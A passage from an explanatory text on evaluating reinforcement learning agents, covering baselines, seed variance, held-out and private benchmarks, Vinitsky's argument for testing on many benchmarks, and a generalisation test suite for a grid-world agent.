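The original model needs to be tested as carefully as the trained one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Most of them reported much lower scores for the original models than other evaluations had found, so some of the apparent gains could come from a poor test set-up. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with better prompting, such as adding a few worked examples, because prompting requires no training.

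On long tasks, partial credit shows progress that success rates don't. An agent that completes nine of ten sub-goals fails the task, just like one that completes none. But partial credit shouldn't replace the success rate, because an agent can earn it by doing only the easy parts.

Training also involves chance, so researchers should repeat it with different random seeds and report how much the results vary. Testing one trained agent on more tasks doesn't reveal this variation. Vinitsky warns that even 50 seeds may be too few for a statistically significant claim (*RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, 2026).

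Outside benchmarks are most informative if researchers don't look at the results until training ends. Otherwise, they may choose checkpoints or settings that happen to suit those benchmarks. Competitions often avoid this by showing a public score during the contest but ranking entries on separate, private tasks. Faisal gives the winning score in the ARC-AGI-3 competition as 72.56%, which is lower than Frieder's public score. Selecting for the public score could explain a difference like this, but so could harder private games.

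### Vinitsky's case for many benchmarks

Researchers still rely on variants of PPO, which is about ten years old. Vinitsky argues that this is because nobody can tell from published results which algorithms are better, not because better ones don't exist. Hardly anyone cares about Atari scores for their own sake, so every algorithm paper that reports a higher score implicitly claims that the improvement will generalise to some other problem the reader cares about.

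A few standard benchmarks provide little support for such a claim, so readers take the idea from a paper and ignore its results. They trust PPO because it has worked in games, robotics and language models. Castro (2025) is similarly concerned in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that research focused on performance may overfit to academic benchmarks and produce techniques that are hard to transfer. Vinitsky's explanation is plausible, but he doesn't test it against others. PPO may also have lasted because it is familiar and good software for it is easy to find.

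Vinitsky's remedy is to test algorithms on a very large number of benchmarks and keep the changes that do best under an agreed ranking rule. Comparing five algorithms in 40 environments with 50 seeds each would take 10,000 training runs, so he recommends fast simulators such as those in PufferLib. He acknowledges that the benchmarks may still not resemble the problem a reader cares about, and that fast simulators favour algorithms that spend most of their time collecting experience rather than updating the network.

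Using fewer seeds per environment can reduce the cost. If the environments are a random sample of the problems we care about, the variance of an algorithm's average score is

σ²_env / E + σ²_seed / (E × S)

Here E is the number of environments, S is the number of seeds in each, σ²_env is the variance between environments and σ²_seed is the variance between seeds. For a fixed number of runs, E × S, the σ²_seed term stays the same while the σ²_env term shrinks as E grows. With 200 runs, it is therefore better to use 40 environments with five seeds each than four environments with 50 seeds each, unless we need a precise result for each environment.

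The formula is weak because it assumes a random sample, and nobody can sample the problems that researchers will face in future. To partly solve this, Whiteson and colleagues propose stating in advance which variations an algorithm should cope with and generating test problems that contain them.

Many benchmarks still can't replace held-out tasks if researchers test each policy only where it trained, as in the original Atari protocol.

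### A test suite for the grid world

To apply the ladder to the ten-by-ten grid world from the first section, suppose the agent now sees the whole map and knows whether it is carrying a key. Half of its training grids contain a wall with one doorway. The other half contain a key that the agent must collect before reaching the goal earns any reward. No training route needs more than eight steps.

| Withheld from training | Test | What a failure would suggest |
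|---|---|---|
| Instances | New positions for the start, doorway, key and goal, with routes of up to eight steps | The agent memorised its training grids |
| Combinations of known parts | A wall and a key in the same grid, with routes of up to eight steps | It can get through a doorway or fetch a key, but can't combine the two |
| Longer horizons | Familiar kinds of grid, with routes of 9–16 and 17–32 steps | It can find its way only over short distances |
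| A whole task family | Conveyor belts that carry the agent an extra cell | It can't work out a new rule |
| A whole environment with another grader | Another team's delivery game, in which a program checks where a parcel ends up | Its skill depends on details of the original grid world |

The step limit has to grow in proportion to the route's length. Training allows 20 steps for routes of up to eight steps, so a 32-step route should have a limit of 80. With the old limit, any route of more than 20 steps would be impossible to complete.

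The conveyor belts must be visible on the map, because otherwise the best move would depend on something the agent can't see. Even then, the agent has had no chance to learn what the belts do during training, so it needs a memory and several attempts at each grid. Doing better on the fifth attempt than on the first would suggest that it had worked out how the belts work. Training a copy of the agent on other grids with belts would show whether it can learn the task at all.

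With 400 grids in each test and each horizon band, the standard error of a 50% success rate is 2.5 percentage points. Ten training runs with different seeds would show how much the agents vary. The results should include the training score, the score of an untrained agent and the share of keys collected in failed episodes.

The delivery game needs the same five actions and map format as the training game, since the policy couldn't otherwise run in it. The researchers should use the delivery game only once, after they fix the training settings and choose the final agents.
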